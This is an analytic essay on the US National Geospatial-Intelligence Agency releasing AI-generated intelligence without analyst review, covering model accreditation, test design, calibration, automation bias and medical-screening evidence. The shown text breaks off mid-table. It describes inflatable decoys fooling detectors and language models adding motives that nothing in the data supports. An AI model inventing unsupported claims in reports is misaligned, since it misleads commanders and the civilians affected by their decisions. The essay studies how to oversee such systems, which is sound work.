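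Steve Hall, NGA's deputy director of analysis, wants his staff to replace long PDF reports with machine-readable intelligence that goes straight to command-and-control systems, according to USGIF's *GEOINTeraction Tuesday* (2026). He prefers ordinary automation to AI for this job because it always gives the same output for the same input. That would make delivery reliable, but it wouldn't stop wrong detections from being delivered. Command systems can also take in data that no one has read, whereas someone has to read a PDF before anything can happen.

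Routine counts can also lead to warnings, because analysts and software use them to decide what is normal. Suppose a model detects ten of an airfield's twelve fighters in clear weather but only five in snow. On the first clear day after a snowy week, the count doubles, and the airfield appears to be filling up although no aircraft has moved.

The usual reply is that after NGA supplies a count, people still have to develop the target, confirm its identity and decide whether to strike. In a March 2026 report on the military AI business, the Brennan Center accepts that commanders and operators are generally supposed to verify AI-generated targets independently. It also warns that AI errors could lead to civilians being misidentified even with people in the loop.

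Manson's reporting gives a reason to take that warning seriously. In an account by GZERO Media (2026), she describes an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets came up on the screen, with little idea why the software had flagged them. Adding large language models had meanwhile raised the number of targets the system could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000. Spending even one minute on each of 5,000 targets would take more than ten eight-hour shifts. One targeter's habits cannot show how often later checks fail across the armed forces, but they do make it unsafe for NGA to skip its own check on the assumption that someone else will do one, since the targeter may be assuming that NGA already has.

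A better answer is to require a check when the use changes. NGA could release the count for monitoring but require an analyst to examine the image before anyone bases a strike or a warning on it. Few routine counts are ever used for targeting, so this would take far less time than reviewing them all. The software would have to enforce the requirement, because a busy targeter will not look up a rule. The Maven Smart System would need to stop users from nominating an unreviewed detection as a target. CDAO now runs that system, so NGA cannot make the change alone.

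NGA could also send only the airfield's total, without each aircraft's position, which would give a targeter less to aim at. That offers little protection if the commander's map already shows the same detections. Without a working software block, NGA would have to judge each routine count by the most dangerous use its readers could make of it, and an airfield count sent to a command at war would probably fail that test.

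## Testing a model before its output goes out unchecked

In peacetime, an airfield count may be harmless enough to release without review, but only if the model counts accurately. When an analyst confirms every detection, false alarms mostly waste the analyst's time. Without that check, false alarms reach readers, so whoever approves the release has to know the model's error rates beforehand.

### The accreditation programme

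NGA's formal check on AI models is Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM, pronounced "A-Game"), which Whitworth announced as a pilot on 30 August 2024. He told reporters that accreditation evaluates "the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures" (Defense Writers Group, 2024). *NGA Launches GEOINT-specific Artificial Intelligence Model Accreditation Pilot* (2024), a press release from four days later, gives the same definition.

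Taken literally, this is an audit of how a developer built and tested a model. NGA could do it without running the model on images the developer has not seen. SpaceNews described the pilot more broadly, as guidelines for evaluating models' performance and accuracy, and added that many specifics were still undecided. The difference matters because a team can follow good procedures and still build a model that fails on images of a snow-covered airfield.

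In his May 2025 keynote, Whitworth said that the agency had established criteria for an "NGA model card". A model card is a short document that accompanies a model and normally sets out its purpose, training data, test results and known weaknesses. Whitworth did not list NGA's criteria, but he mentioned legal and ethical standards, reliability, "integrity and precision" and security compliance. He gave no figures for any of them. Other organisations that build models for maps and satellite images had no common format for model cards. In November 2025, the Open Geospatial Consortium, a standards body, proposed a working group to write one and described the lack of a standard as a bottleneck (OGC, 2025).

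The agency had accredited two models by the time of the keynote. NGA Maven uses one, and an Intelligence Community partner developed the other. Whitworth did not say which objects the models detect or where.

A year later the agency opened the process to companies. SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026) reported that a computer-vision accreditation campaign would run until 21 July 2026. It quoted Markham as saying that NGA "neither has the time nor the expertise" to build the most advanced models from scratch. The process takes 90 days, according to ISS Tracker, and companies that pass could have an advantage in competing for contracts. NGA does not appear to have announced how many models it has accredited since the first two.

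Opening accreditation to companies makes independent testing more important, because a company with a contract at stake has an incentive to tune its model to a test it can predict. NGA had a milder conflict of interest. The agency's *NGA announces Chief AI Officer* lists both AGAIM and recommending new AI projects among Munsell's duties, and an official who has backed a project may be reluctant to fail its model. The March 2025 reorganisation, which made Munsell director of AI standards and gave AI programmes and AI mission to other people, probably reduced this conflict.

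### Use by analysts or release without them

NGA's public descriptions of accreditation do not mention releasing model output without review. SpaceNews wrote that the pilot was for models "used by its analysts", which implies that a person sees the results.

At the launch, a reporter asked Whitworth whether companies would have to take part. He declined to discuss a mandate, but said that if a model on a GEOINT system supports a "confirm" or "probable" type of call, NGA would expect the model to be accredited. Those terms express how certain an identification is. The expectation applies whether a person or software makes the identification, but it doesn't imply that an accredited model needs no further check.

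It is also unclear whether the unreviewed products came only from accredited models. Whitworth announced the first two accreditations on 21 May 2025, and thirteen days later he described the label for machine-generated products as already in use. NGA had many more than two models by then. In August 2024 he had called the number "significant" and declined to give it. Some or all of the products may have come from unaccredited models, in which case accreditation was not yet a condition for release, or from software that does not use computer vision.

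NGA would do better to approve models separately for assisting analysts and for releasing reports without review. A model with 80 per cent precision could greatly help an analyst, who strikes out the false detections, and still be unfit to send reports directly to a commander. Approval for unreviewed release should therefore specify the object types, places, sensors and release threshold it covers, and software should hold back anything outside those limits.

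### Images that match the job

A test result applies only to images like those in the test. In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No-Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, Whitworth said that an object NGA has to identify fills about 0.02 per cent of the view. In an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, that is 200 pixels, or a patch about 14 pixels across. With so few pixels, a little snow or a different sensor can change the result.

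Maven's history is a good argument for approving models place by place. Its training data was skewed towards deserts, according to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, an article on the site of the education company DeepLearning.AI. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, recounts that the algorithms then struggled with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Of more than 1,500 algorithms in 2021–22, only about two dozen were selected for use there.

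The test images also have to be new to the model. If a developer randomly splits weekly images of an airfield between training and testing, the same parked aircraft will appear in both sets, and the model can score well by having learned that airfield. Keeping whole sites out of training is safer, and it is safer still if someone other than the developer holds the test images. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, has started to offer this kind of test. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) describes a service in which developers volunteer models for testing on unseen data. The first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety, so NGA would need its own version for satellite images.

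For a product that reports on the same place daily, the test should include many images of each site in slightly different light. A model that counts correctly in one image may miscount in the next, so the tester should score the whole series as well as each count.

A less obvious mistake is to use too few empty images. Suppose a model finds 90 per cent of the image tiles that contain an aircraft and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of those that don't. If half of 1,000 test tiles contain aircraft, it flags 450 correctly and 5 wrongly:

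precision in the test = 450 / 455 = 99 per cent

In a search of 100,000 tiles of open country, only 100 might contain an aircraft. The same model would then flag 90 tiles correctly and 999 wrongly:

precision in use = 90 / 1,089 = 8 per cent

Aircraft are much rarer in open country than in the test, so nearly all the model's alarms there are false, even though the model is no worse than before. A product that monitors known airfields can therefore be fit to release even if one that uses the same model to search a whole region is not.

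### Results for each type of object

A model can score well on average and still fail on the objects that matter most. Suppose a test contains 950 trucks and 50 missile launchers, and the model finds 912 of the trucks but only 20 of the launchers. Its overall recall is 93 per cent, but it has missed 60 per cent of the launchers.

Even the figure for launchers is imprecise. With only 50 examples, a measured recall of 40 per cent is compatible with a true recall of about 28 to 54 per cent. High accuracy takes even more examples to establish. If a tester checks 300 detections of one type and finds no errors, the tester can conclude, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, only that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. Showing a rate below one in a thousand requires about 3,000 detections without an error. NGA may not have 3,000 images of a rare launcher, in which case it cannot show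 that its model is accurate enough for some uses, however good the model is.

People also have to label the test images, and labelled images are in short supply. *Point, click, destroy* estimates that training alone requires perhaps 10,000 accurately labelled images per algorithm. NGA once planned to buy more than $700 million worth of labelling from industry, according to news items on NGA's AI overview. Yet Whitworth told the Defense Writers Group that labelling was an "additional tax" on the time of analysts who were already recording what they saw in another format. NGA is also exploring synthetic labelling. Artificial examples can help train a model, but a test built from them would mainly show how well the model handles artificial examples.

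A test should also measure how accurately the model locates objects, since NGA's goals include automating the geolocation accuracy of detections. A 30-metre error would not change a count of aircraft at an airfield, but it could place a vehicle in the wrong compound.

### Whether 0.9 means nine times in ten

A model is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. To check this, a tester groups detections by score, has people verify them, and compares each group's average score with the share of detections that were correct. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 detections.

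| Average score | Detections | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 540 | 90 per cent | 5 points |
| 0.85 | 300 | 225 | 75 per cent | 10 points |
| 0.75 | 100 | 60 | 60 per cent | 15 points |

This model is overconfident throughout. Weighting each gap by its number of detections gives an average of 7.5 points, a measure called the expected calibration error:

0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 15 = 7.5

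Miscalibrated confidence scores are usually easy to correct. Engineers fit a curve that converts raw scores into observed accuracy rates, so the software reports 0.90 where the model gave 0.95. NGA could then base its release threshold on the error rate it is willing to accept.

A model that is well calibrated on average can still be badly calibrated in particular conditions. For example, detections with a score of 0.9 might be right 98 per cent of the time over desert but only 58 per cent over snow. If four-fifths of these detections in the test come from desert and the rest from snow, 90 per cent are right overall and the model appears perfectly calibrated at that score. A commander in a snowy region would still be relying on detections that are wrong 42 per cent of the time. The tester therefore has to compare scores with accuracy separately for each season, sensor and type of terrain.

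Military users could supply some of the verified answers when they validate labels in the Maven Smart System. But if targeters click "accept" without looking, an overconfident model will appear well calibrated. Users also validate mainly what the software shows them, so their answers provide little information about objects it missed.

### Decoys and updates

In late 2020, soldiers and Marines in an exercise called Scarlet Dragon used commercial satellite images and an algorithm to identify a tank at Fort Bragg, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. The tank was an inflatable stand-in, which was sensible for training, but an enemy can also put out inflatable tanks, and an unreviewed report would list them as real.

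If the people who label the test images work only from those images, a good decoy will fool them as well as the model, and they will mark the model's mistake as a correct detection. The test therefore needs some scenes whose contents someone has confirmed on the ground. Military exercises are a good source because the organisers know which tanks are real and can add camouflage nets, paint and damaged vehicles.

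When Whitworth launched AGAIM, he warned that "very clever adversaries" would confound both the training data and the models. He said he trusted analysts with 10 to 40 years' experience to recognise the deception quickly and have the model recalibrated. This safeguard works only while those analysts still look at some of the images.

Every such correction produces a new version of the model, which can be better on average but worse on one type of object. Before releasing a new version, NGA should run it and the old one on the same images and compare their results for each type of object. It also has to replace some of the test images from time to time, or developers will gradually fit their models to those images.

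Testing is harder when models are trained quickly. In May 2025 Whitworth praised GAMBLER, an NGA system that lets troops in the field train a model for their own needs in hours or days instead of months. A 90-day accreditation process is too slow for that. Whitworth promised to make accreditation "swift and repeatable", and a standard set of automated tests could compare two versions of a model within hours. But a field model for an object that NGA has never tested would still need new labelled images, and until those are available, a person should check its output.

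A model sometimes needs re-testing even when it has not changed. Markham told Congress in March 2026 that NGA was preparing for commercial satellites with better resolution. Sharper images should help eventually, but an aircraft that used to cover 14 pixels may now cover 28, and a model trained on the smaller version may do worse at first. NGA has also adapted its models to run on other organisations' platforms, where the software may resize or compress an image differently before the model receives it.

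### What is public about accuracy

The 2024 figures for Maven's accuracy, about 60 per cent on tanks and half that in snow, came from Bloomberg, which also reported human accuracy. In the version carried by the news platform Nordot, soldiers correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time. The DeepLearning.AI article gives the same 60 and 84 per cent figures, but for objects in general, and attributes the 84 per cent to human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps.

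If these are recall figures, Maven missed 40 tanks in every 100 and the soldiers missed 16. The figures don't measure precision, because a system could identify 60 per cent of tanks and still raise any number of false alarms. The models have since changed, so the figures are now useful mainly as a warning that the people used for comparison also make mistakes, in this case 16 in every 100.

NGA uses that standard in its overview, which refers to improving its models' accuracy to "meet or exceed" human performance. The phrase appears in a list of "key objectives" with which Maven has "already successfully aided" commanders, so it could mean that the models have reached human accuracy or only that they are getting closer. NGA cites no test for the claim. Anyone relying on it would want to know which people the models matched, how long those people had with each image, and whether the comparison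 included snow and decoys. The Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at the US Military Academy, is more cautious and writes that algorithms can exceed people in scale "but not necessarily in accuracy".

The numbers that NGA's leaders do give are mostly about speed. In the May 2025 keynote, Whitworth called inference speed the best way to measure a year's progress. The 80 per cent improvement he reported may be largely due to hardware. Nine months earlier, he had complained that NGA's computing power was stuck at the level of 2016 or 2017 and that the growing number of detections was slowing it down.

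NGA has a good reason to keep detailed results secret, because adversaries could use a public table of recall by vehicle type to learn which disguises work. The agency could still disclose how many images a typical accreditation test uses, who holds them, and how many models have failed, without helping anyone hide a vehicle. The only public evidence that NGA's models match its analysts is the agency's own statement.

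### When the sentence is wrong

The written text is a second source of error and needs its own test. Even if the model correctly detects twelve fighters, the report can call them bombers, give the time of the image in the wrong time zone, or turn a "probable" identification into a confirmed one. A report written by a language model can also add a motive that nothing in the data supports.

AGAIM does not seem to cover these errors. When a reporter asked at the launch whether the pilot would address generative AI, Whitworth shifted the discussion from language models to visual ones. DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024) reported that the pilot would include both traditional computer vision and generative AI, with his "large visual model" as the example. The 2026 campaign is also for computer-vision models. An unaccredited model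 could therefore write reports from an accredited detector's output.

This gap is small when the text comes from a fixed template. Engineers can list every sentence the template can produce and check the rules for filling in its blanks, including when data are missing. They can also tie the wording to calibrated scores, so that "probable" appears only when a score falls within a set range. Some of NGA's automated text probably comes from templates. Whitworth said at the launch that computer vision, which NGA has used for decades, "does detections and then sometimes renders automatic findings and text", and any such text produced decades ago cannot have come from a modern language model.

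Testers can't check every sentence a language model might write, so they sample its reports. They usually test for faithfulness, meaning that the source material supports everything in the text. A tester breaks each report into single claims and marks each claim as supported by the input, contradicted by it or absent from it. The last category matters most here, because an invented motive rarely contradicts anything in a list of detections and may even be true.

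A small error rate per claim produces a much larger error rate per report. If a report makes eight claims and each has a 99 per cent chance of being supported, independently of the others, about 92 per cent of reports will be fully supported. An agency that released 1,000 such reports a day would send out about 77 with at least one unsupported claim, while a template with correctly written rules would add no unsupported claims.

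NGA began training language models on its past reports in 2025. This training could improve a model's vocabulary but also make it more likely to give explanations it has no evidence for. An analyst who reports a jump from four fighters to twelve normally explains it, using intercepts or other sources that the model may not have. A model trained on thousands of such reports can learn to add an explanation even without those sources. The test set should therefore include many cases in which the correct report gives a count and no reason for it.

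Vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in words, are even harder to test because they can go from the image to the sentence in one step. When a separate detector produces a list of detections, a tester can compare the report with that list to find where an error arose. Without the list, a wrong count could come from misreading the image or from a mistake in writing the report. When Whitworth spoke to The Cipher Brief in spring 2025, NGA was running at least three tests of multimodal models, which combine images with text and other data. He said they showed promise, but that text models do not necessarily understand location data or what computer vision does with an image.

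The template is the better choice for a product that no analyst will review, unless readers need something it cannot express. If NGA wants a language model's more natural prose, it could use ordinary software to compare every number, place, time and object type in the draft with the detections, and send out the template version whenever they differ. This check is reliable for counts but much less so for phrases like "in preparation for an exercise", which can be worded in many ways. The safest rule is therefore to have the language model describe only what the detections contain and leave any statement of cause or intent to an analyst.

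## Estimating the errors that an analyst's check would have caught

Even a well-tested model makes mistakes, and test results give only error rates. Anyone deciding whether to drop per-item confirmation has to convert those rates into numbers of wrong reports, then estimate how many an analyst would have caught. The arithmetic is simple, but it is much harder to know how reliably analysts catch errors, and NGA does not appear to have published how often its analysts overrule its models.

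### A worked example

In this invented example, NGA watches 10,000 sites, of which 200 hold a certain type of missile launcher. The model's recall is 90 per cent, so it flags 180 of the 200. Its false-alarm rate, the share of empty sites it wrongly flags, is 1 per cent, so it also flags 98 of the 9,800 empty sites. If NGA releases all 278 flags as reports, about 65 per cent of them are right.

Suppose instead that an analyst checks every flag, accepting 95 per cent of the true ones and rejecting 80 per cent of the false ones. NGA then releases 171 true reports and about 20 false ones, and precision rises to 90 per cent. But the analyst also rejects 9 real launchers, so 29 are missing from the reports, including the 20 that the model never flagged.

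NGA could also do without the analyst and raise the release threshold. If that lowers recall to 75 per cent and the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent, NGA releases 150 true reports and about 10 false ones. Precision is 94 per cent, higher than with the analyst, but NGA misses 50 launchers instead of 29.

The same sums work for any product of this kind. Let N be the number of sites, p the share that hold the object, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate. Let a be the share of true flags that the analyst accepts, and b the share of false flags that the analyst accepts by mistake. Then

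true reports = N × p × r × a

false reports = N × (1 − p) × f × b

missed objects = N × p × (1 − r × a)

Without an analyst, a and b are both 1.

A stricter threshold can therefore replace the analyst's check on false reports. Here it leaves about 10 fewer false reports than the analyst does but misses 21 more launchers, so it is the better choice only if a miss does less than half the harm of a false report. The analyst's check stops 78 false reports but also 9 true ones, so if a miss does more than about nine times the harm of a false report, NGA would do better to release every flag. That calculation leaves out the effect on readers, who may stop taking alerts seriously when one in three is wrong.

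NGA could also combine the two methods by releasing flags above the stricter threshold automatically and sending the analyst only the 118 between the old threshold and the new one. If the analyst is as accurate as before, NGA releases about 178 true reports and 27 false ones, with less than half the work for the analyst. This estimate probably overstates the analyst's accuracy, since the flags between the two thresholds are the hardest to judge.

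| | True reports | False reports | Precision | Launchers missed | Flags the analyst reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release every flag | 180 | 98 | 65 per cent | 20 | 0 |
| Analyst checks every flag | 171 | 20 | 90 per cent | 29 | 278 |
| Stricter threshold, no analyst | 150 | 10 | 94 per cent | 50 | 0 |
| Analyst checks only the middle flags | 178 | 27 | 87 per cent | 22 | 118 |

### Rarer objects and less careful analysts

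These results depend heavily on how common the launchers are. Multiplying three ratios gives the odds that a report is right:

odds = p / (1 − p) × r / f × a / b

When the analyst checks every flag, there are 0.0204 × 90 × 4.75, or about 8.7, true reports for each false one. The analyst's check multiplies this ratio by 4.75. The stricter threshold improves precision more because it raises r / f from 90 to 750, a factor of 8.3.

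If only 20 of the 10,000 sites hold a launcher, the odds fall about tenfold, and neither the analyst nor the stricter threshold can make up for that. Releasing every flag would produce 18 true reports and 100 false ones, a precision of 15 per cent. The analyst would raise precision to 46 per cent and the stricter threshold to 60 per cent. To get back to 94 per cent without an analyst or a further loss of recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.01 per cent. Showing that a model is that good would take about 30,000 empty test sites with no false alarms.

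The analyst's care matters just as much. Suppose there are 200 launchers again, but the analyst accepts 99 per cent of the true flags and 95 per cent of the false ones. NGA releases 178 true reports and 93 false ones. Precision is 66 per cent, barely better than with no check, although every report has an analyst's approval. Readers would be better off with the same reports marked as unchecked.

### How well people check machines

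Experiments give some idea of how real reviewers behave. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. Their task, similar to NGA's, was to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, each participant completed ten rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds in each to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, the participant then received advice and could change the answer. The researchers said the advice came from either an AI or a human analyst, described as extensively tested or still in training, and they randomized whether it was correct.

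People with the least background in AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The figure rose to 25 per cent among people who knew a little more, then fell to 16 per cent among those who knew the most. People also switched more often in harder rounds, and less often if they had done well in practice. These figures include switches to right answers as well as wrong ones, so they measure the AI's influence but not how often it misled people.

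*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) came closer to measuring that. It ran the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds where the AI's advice was wrong, the probability of switching to the wrong answer was 18 per cent for the public and 8 per cent for the cadets, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores.

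That result is encouraging for a military agency, but it probably overstates how well a reviewer would do. The cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, whereas an analyst confirming a detection usually sees the box first. The experiment also could not test whether people notice objects that the machine has missed. Cadets were almost twice as likely to switch answers when the researchers described the adviser as well tested. A model's accreditation might have the same effect on analysts, which would help when the model is right but also lead them to accept its errors.

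People can also trust a machine too little. Kahn and colleagues classed about 45 per cent of trials in both groups as rejections of correct AI advice. This figure is probably too high, because they analysed nearly as many trials as there were easier rounds with AI advice. The trials therefore seem to include people who already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change.

Analysts can become worse at catching a model's errors when the model improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. In the launcher example, halving the false-alarm rate would leave 49 false flags. If the analyst then became less careful and rejected only 40 per cent of them, 29 false reports would go out, compared with 20 before the improvement.

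Maven's users have ranged from rejecting its output to accepting it routinely. Manson says in Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that analysts in Somalia quickly stopped using the first algorithms, whose boxes flickered on and off and picked up everything. Years later, the army targeter in GZERO Media's account was clicking "accept" again and again. Manson also told Hendrix that people were originally present at six points in the decision cycle that can lead to a strike. Under the Maven Smart System, computers were replacing them at three of those points, and a person supervised the computer at one of the three. Her reporting on this dates from 2023 and 2024.

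The targeter's story does not show how many of the targets he accepted were wrong. If most were right, accepting most of them was reasonable. An agency can test its reviewers by secretly mixing flags with known answers into their queue. If an analyst rejects 80 of 100 planted false flags, the true rejection rate is probably between about 71 and 87 per cent.

Even a careful reviewer may not improve on the machine. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, where 1 is a gap of one standard deviation), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

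Combining people with AI generally beat either alone when the people were better at the task (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one experiment, people identified birds with 81 per cent accuracy and the AI with 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55 per cent accurate and the AI 73 per cent, but together they reached only 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule the machine.

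More than 95 per cent of the systems studied left the final decision to a person, as per-item confirmation does. If NGA's models match or exceed human performance, an analyst's check could make identification less accurate on average. That is a fair argument for dropping the check, but results varied greatly between experiments. NGA's analysts may also have information that a detector never receives, such as intercepted messages or knowledge of the site, which could make them better than the model at judging the flags that matter most.

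*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is the closest evidence for reports that a language model writes, as it covers only generative AI. AI agents did the review, and the October 2026 run drew on 420 papers. People with AI again outperformed people alone (g = 0.53) but did worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 measurements included AI working alone. People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of the task. That fits with giving analysts only the uncertain flags, though the review cannot show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

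### What happened when hospitals removed a reader

Medical imaging is the closest field in which researchers have tested taking people out of the review of individual images. Like NGA, it has too many images for too few specialists. Doctors call recall "sensitivity". They use "specificity" for the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears, which is 100 per cent minus the false-alarm rate.

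In Britain, two people read each breast-screening X-ray. An arbitration step settles disagreements and, at some centres, also reviews cases in which both readers want to call the woman back. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader with Google's AI for 45,602 past cases, then had pairs of specialists arbitrate. Sensitivity was 49.2 per cent and specificity 96.8 per cent with the AI, compared with 48.0 and 96.5 per cent with two human readers. The researchers estimated that reading time would fall by 40 per cent. Sensitivity looks low because they counted every cancer found within 39 months, including many that no reader had noticed at the time.

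This study also gives real values for the check in the launcher example. The AI or the first reader flagged about 473 women with cancer and 5,300 without. After arbitration, about 356 and 1,440 of them were still flagged, so the human check kept 75 per cent of the true flags and rejected 73 per cent of the false ones. An analyst with those rates would leave 135 true reports and about 27 false ones, which is fewer true reports and more false ones than the stricter threshold leaves without an analyst.

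A hospital that counted only the cancers doctors found at the original screening would have thought its specialists far more reliable than they were, because they kept about 93 per cent of those. Of 93 cancers that the AI correctly flagged and the specialists dismissed, 80 were found only between screenings or at the next one. The specialists sometimes had good reason to doubt the AI, which had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases where the cancer's position was known.

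A Spanish trial went further and let software clear low-risk images without a radiologist reading them. It assessed the images of 31,301 women with both the ordinary method and the AI method. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the AI method cut radiologists' workload by 63.6 per cent. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, but the share of women called back also rose, from 4.8 to 5.5 per cent.

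According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the two methods together found 252 cancers. The AI method missed 24 of them and the ordinary method missed 54. Of the AI method's 24 misses, 11 occurred because the software had rated the images low risk and no radiologist read them. Leaving images unread therefore lost some detections, but the AI's help with the remaining images added more than were lost.

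In the largest randomised trial, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues assigned 105,934 women in Sweden either to ordinary double reading or to a system in which AI decided whether one radiologist or two would read the images (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without it, while specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. The trial is good evidence for removing a second reader, but it did not test removing both, because at least one radiologist read every image. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research up to 2025, concludes that nobody has produced the evidence needed to treat AI as an autonomous replacement for radiologists.

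Researchers have tested software that identifies normal chest X-rays and removes them from the radiologist's queue. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies and put overall sensitivity at 97.8 per cent. They consider the technology ready for use. However, only two of the studies were prospective, and the only large one under real conditions was by members of the review team. That study recorded no false alarms and classed 45 per cent of a general screening population as abnormal, whereas the review gives the usual share of abnormal images as 1 to 20 per cent. The study's results therefore need independent confirmation.

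An Indian study in the same review shows that a high success rate can mislead when the thing sought is rare. The software classed just over a million chest X-rays as normal, and it was correct for about 99.9 per cent of them. But it missed 1,011 of the 3,033 abnormal ones, or a third. An agency's "nothing to report" messages could be just as accurate while missing a third of the launchers.

Hospitals can avoid most such misses by setting the software to clear an image only when it rates the image very likely to be normal. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) notes that studies have reached sensitivities above 99 per cent this way, but with specificities of only 28 to 67 per cent. At 28 per cent specificity, people still have to read nearly three-quarters of the normal images. In Britain they have to read all of them, because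 the rules require a human operator to sign each report.

### One flaw at many sites

The launcher example gives average numbers of errors, but the actual number can be far from the average because models tend to repeat a mistake wherever its cause recurs. Suppose the 9,800 empty sites form 98 groups of 100, each with its own style of shed, and the model has a 1 per cent chance of mistaking any given style for a launcher. The average is still 98 false flags. If the errors were independent, the total would nearly always be between about 70 and 130. With errors shared across each group, there is a 37 per cent chance of no false flags and a 26 per cent chance of 200 or more.

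Shared errors also make a test less informative than it looks. Statisticians estimate the effective size of such a test as

effective number of sites = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of sites, m the size of each group and ρ (rho) the correlation between errors within a group, from 0 for none to 1 for identical errors. With ρ at 1, the 9,800 sites tell a tester no more than 98 independent ones would. Even with ρ at only 0.1, they are worth about 900.

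Requiring the model to flag the same site on two different days before NGA releases a report may not reduce false alarms much. The requirement would cut the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent if the errors were independent, but a shed that the model misidentifies on Monday is still there on Tuesday, so the model may make the same error again. A radar image would be more useful as the second image, since it is less likely to contain the same misleading detail.

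Shared causes of error have already affected real systems. Manson told Hendrix that spray on the camera lens of a small drone boat could sometimes stop an algorithm from tracking a vessel. In rough seas, that could happen to many boats at once. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a live trial of Google's AI at 12 British sites. The researchers had already tested the software on 115,973 past mammograms, but the trial data differed enough from the earlier data that they had to reset the threshold.

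An analyst working through a queue may notice that the same shed keeps coming up. Software that judges each flag separately will miss the repetition, but engineers can program it to hold back unusual batches. In the launcher example, it could stop automatic release and call an analyst when the day's total is far above normal or when many new flags look alike. This would catch a sudden rush of false reports. It would be less effective against a flaw that hides launchers, although an unusually low total could also trigger a review.

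### Deception and answers that never arrive

The medical trials tested a different kind of release from the one NGA described. Their software cleared images in which it found nothing, and people still read the suspicious ones. The nearest NGA equivalent is an unreviewed report that a site is empty. An unreviewed report that a launcher is present is more like telling a patient she has cancer before a doctor has read the scan, which none of these trials tested.

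Tumours also don't try to deceive the software. An adversary who learns which shapes the model recognises can use them at many sites. Suppose it sets up 40 inflatable launchers at empty sites and the model gives them all high scores. All 40 pass the stricter threshold, and NGA releases 150 true reports and 50 false ones, which cuts precision from 94 per cent to 75. An analyst who recognises one decoy can look for the rest, but one who accepts the first will probably accept them all. Such countermeasures can be cheap. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, report that fairly basic electronic jamming easily foiled autonomous drones that American start-ups had sent to Ukraine.

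Doctors usually learn eventually whether a diagnosis was right, through a biopsy or later illness. In intelligence, nobody may ever look inside a shed that a report describes, so an agency can go on counting a mistaken report as a success. Missed objects are even harder to count because there is no report to recheck.

Two separate searches of the same places can give a rough estimate of what both missed:

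missed by both = (found only by A × found only by B) / found by both

In the Spanish trial, the AI method alone found 54 cancers, the ordinary method alone found 24, and both found 174. By the formula, both missed about 7 more. The true number is probably much higher, because the formula assumes that a cancer one method misses is no harder than average for the other to find. At the Swedish trial's rate of 1.55 per 1,000, about 49 of the Spanish women would develop a cancer between screenings, although some of those cancers would have been absent or too small to see when the women had their X-rays.

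NGA could make the same estimate before releasing a product by having analysts search a sample of sites without seeing the model's flags. It should treat the result as a minimum, since both the analysts and the model are likely to miss a launcher under a good camouflage net.

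## Labelling products and correcting them after release

The damage a wrong report does after release depends on whether readers know how much to trust it and on how quickly the agency finds and withdraws it. NGA has described its label for machine-generated reports in general terms.

### What the label shows

Whitworth's "machine-generated GEOINT" template goes around each product, so it is presumably a border rather than a line of text. It includes a matrix that shows whether a machine did the exploitation or the dissemination, and software fills in the details. Breaking Defense compared the label to the nutritional information on a package. NGA declined to release an image of the template, so its exact layout is unknown.

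Two steps, each done by a person or by software, give four combinations.

| Exploitation | Dissemination | What a commander can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Person | This is an ordinary report and presumably has no label. |
| Analyst | Software | An analyst examined the image. The added risk is in delivery, such as an old version or a wrong address. |
| Software | Person | Someone chose to send the report but may never have looked at the image. |
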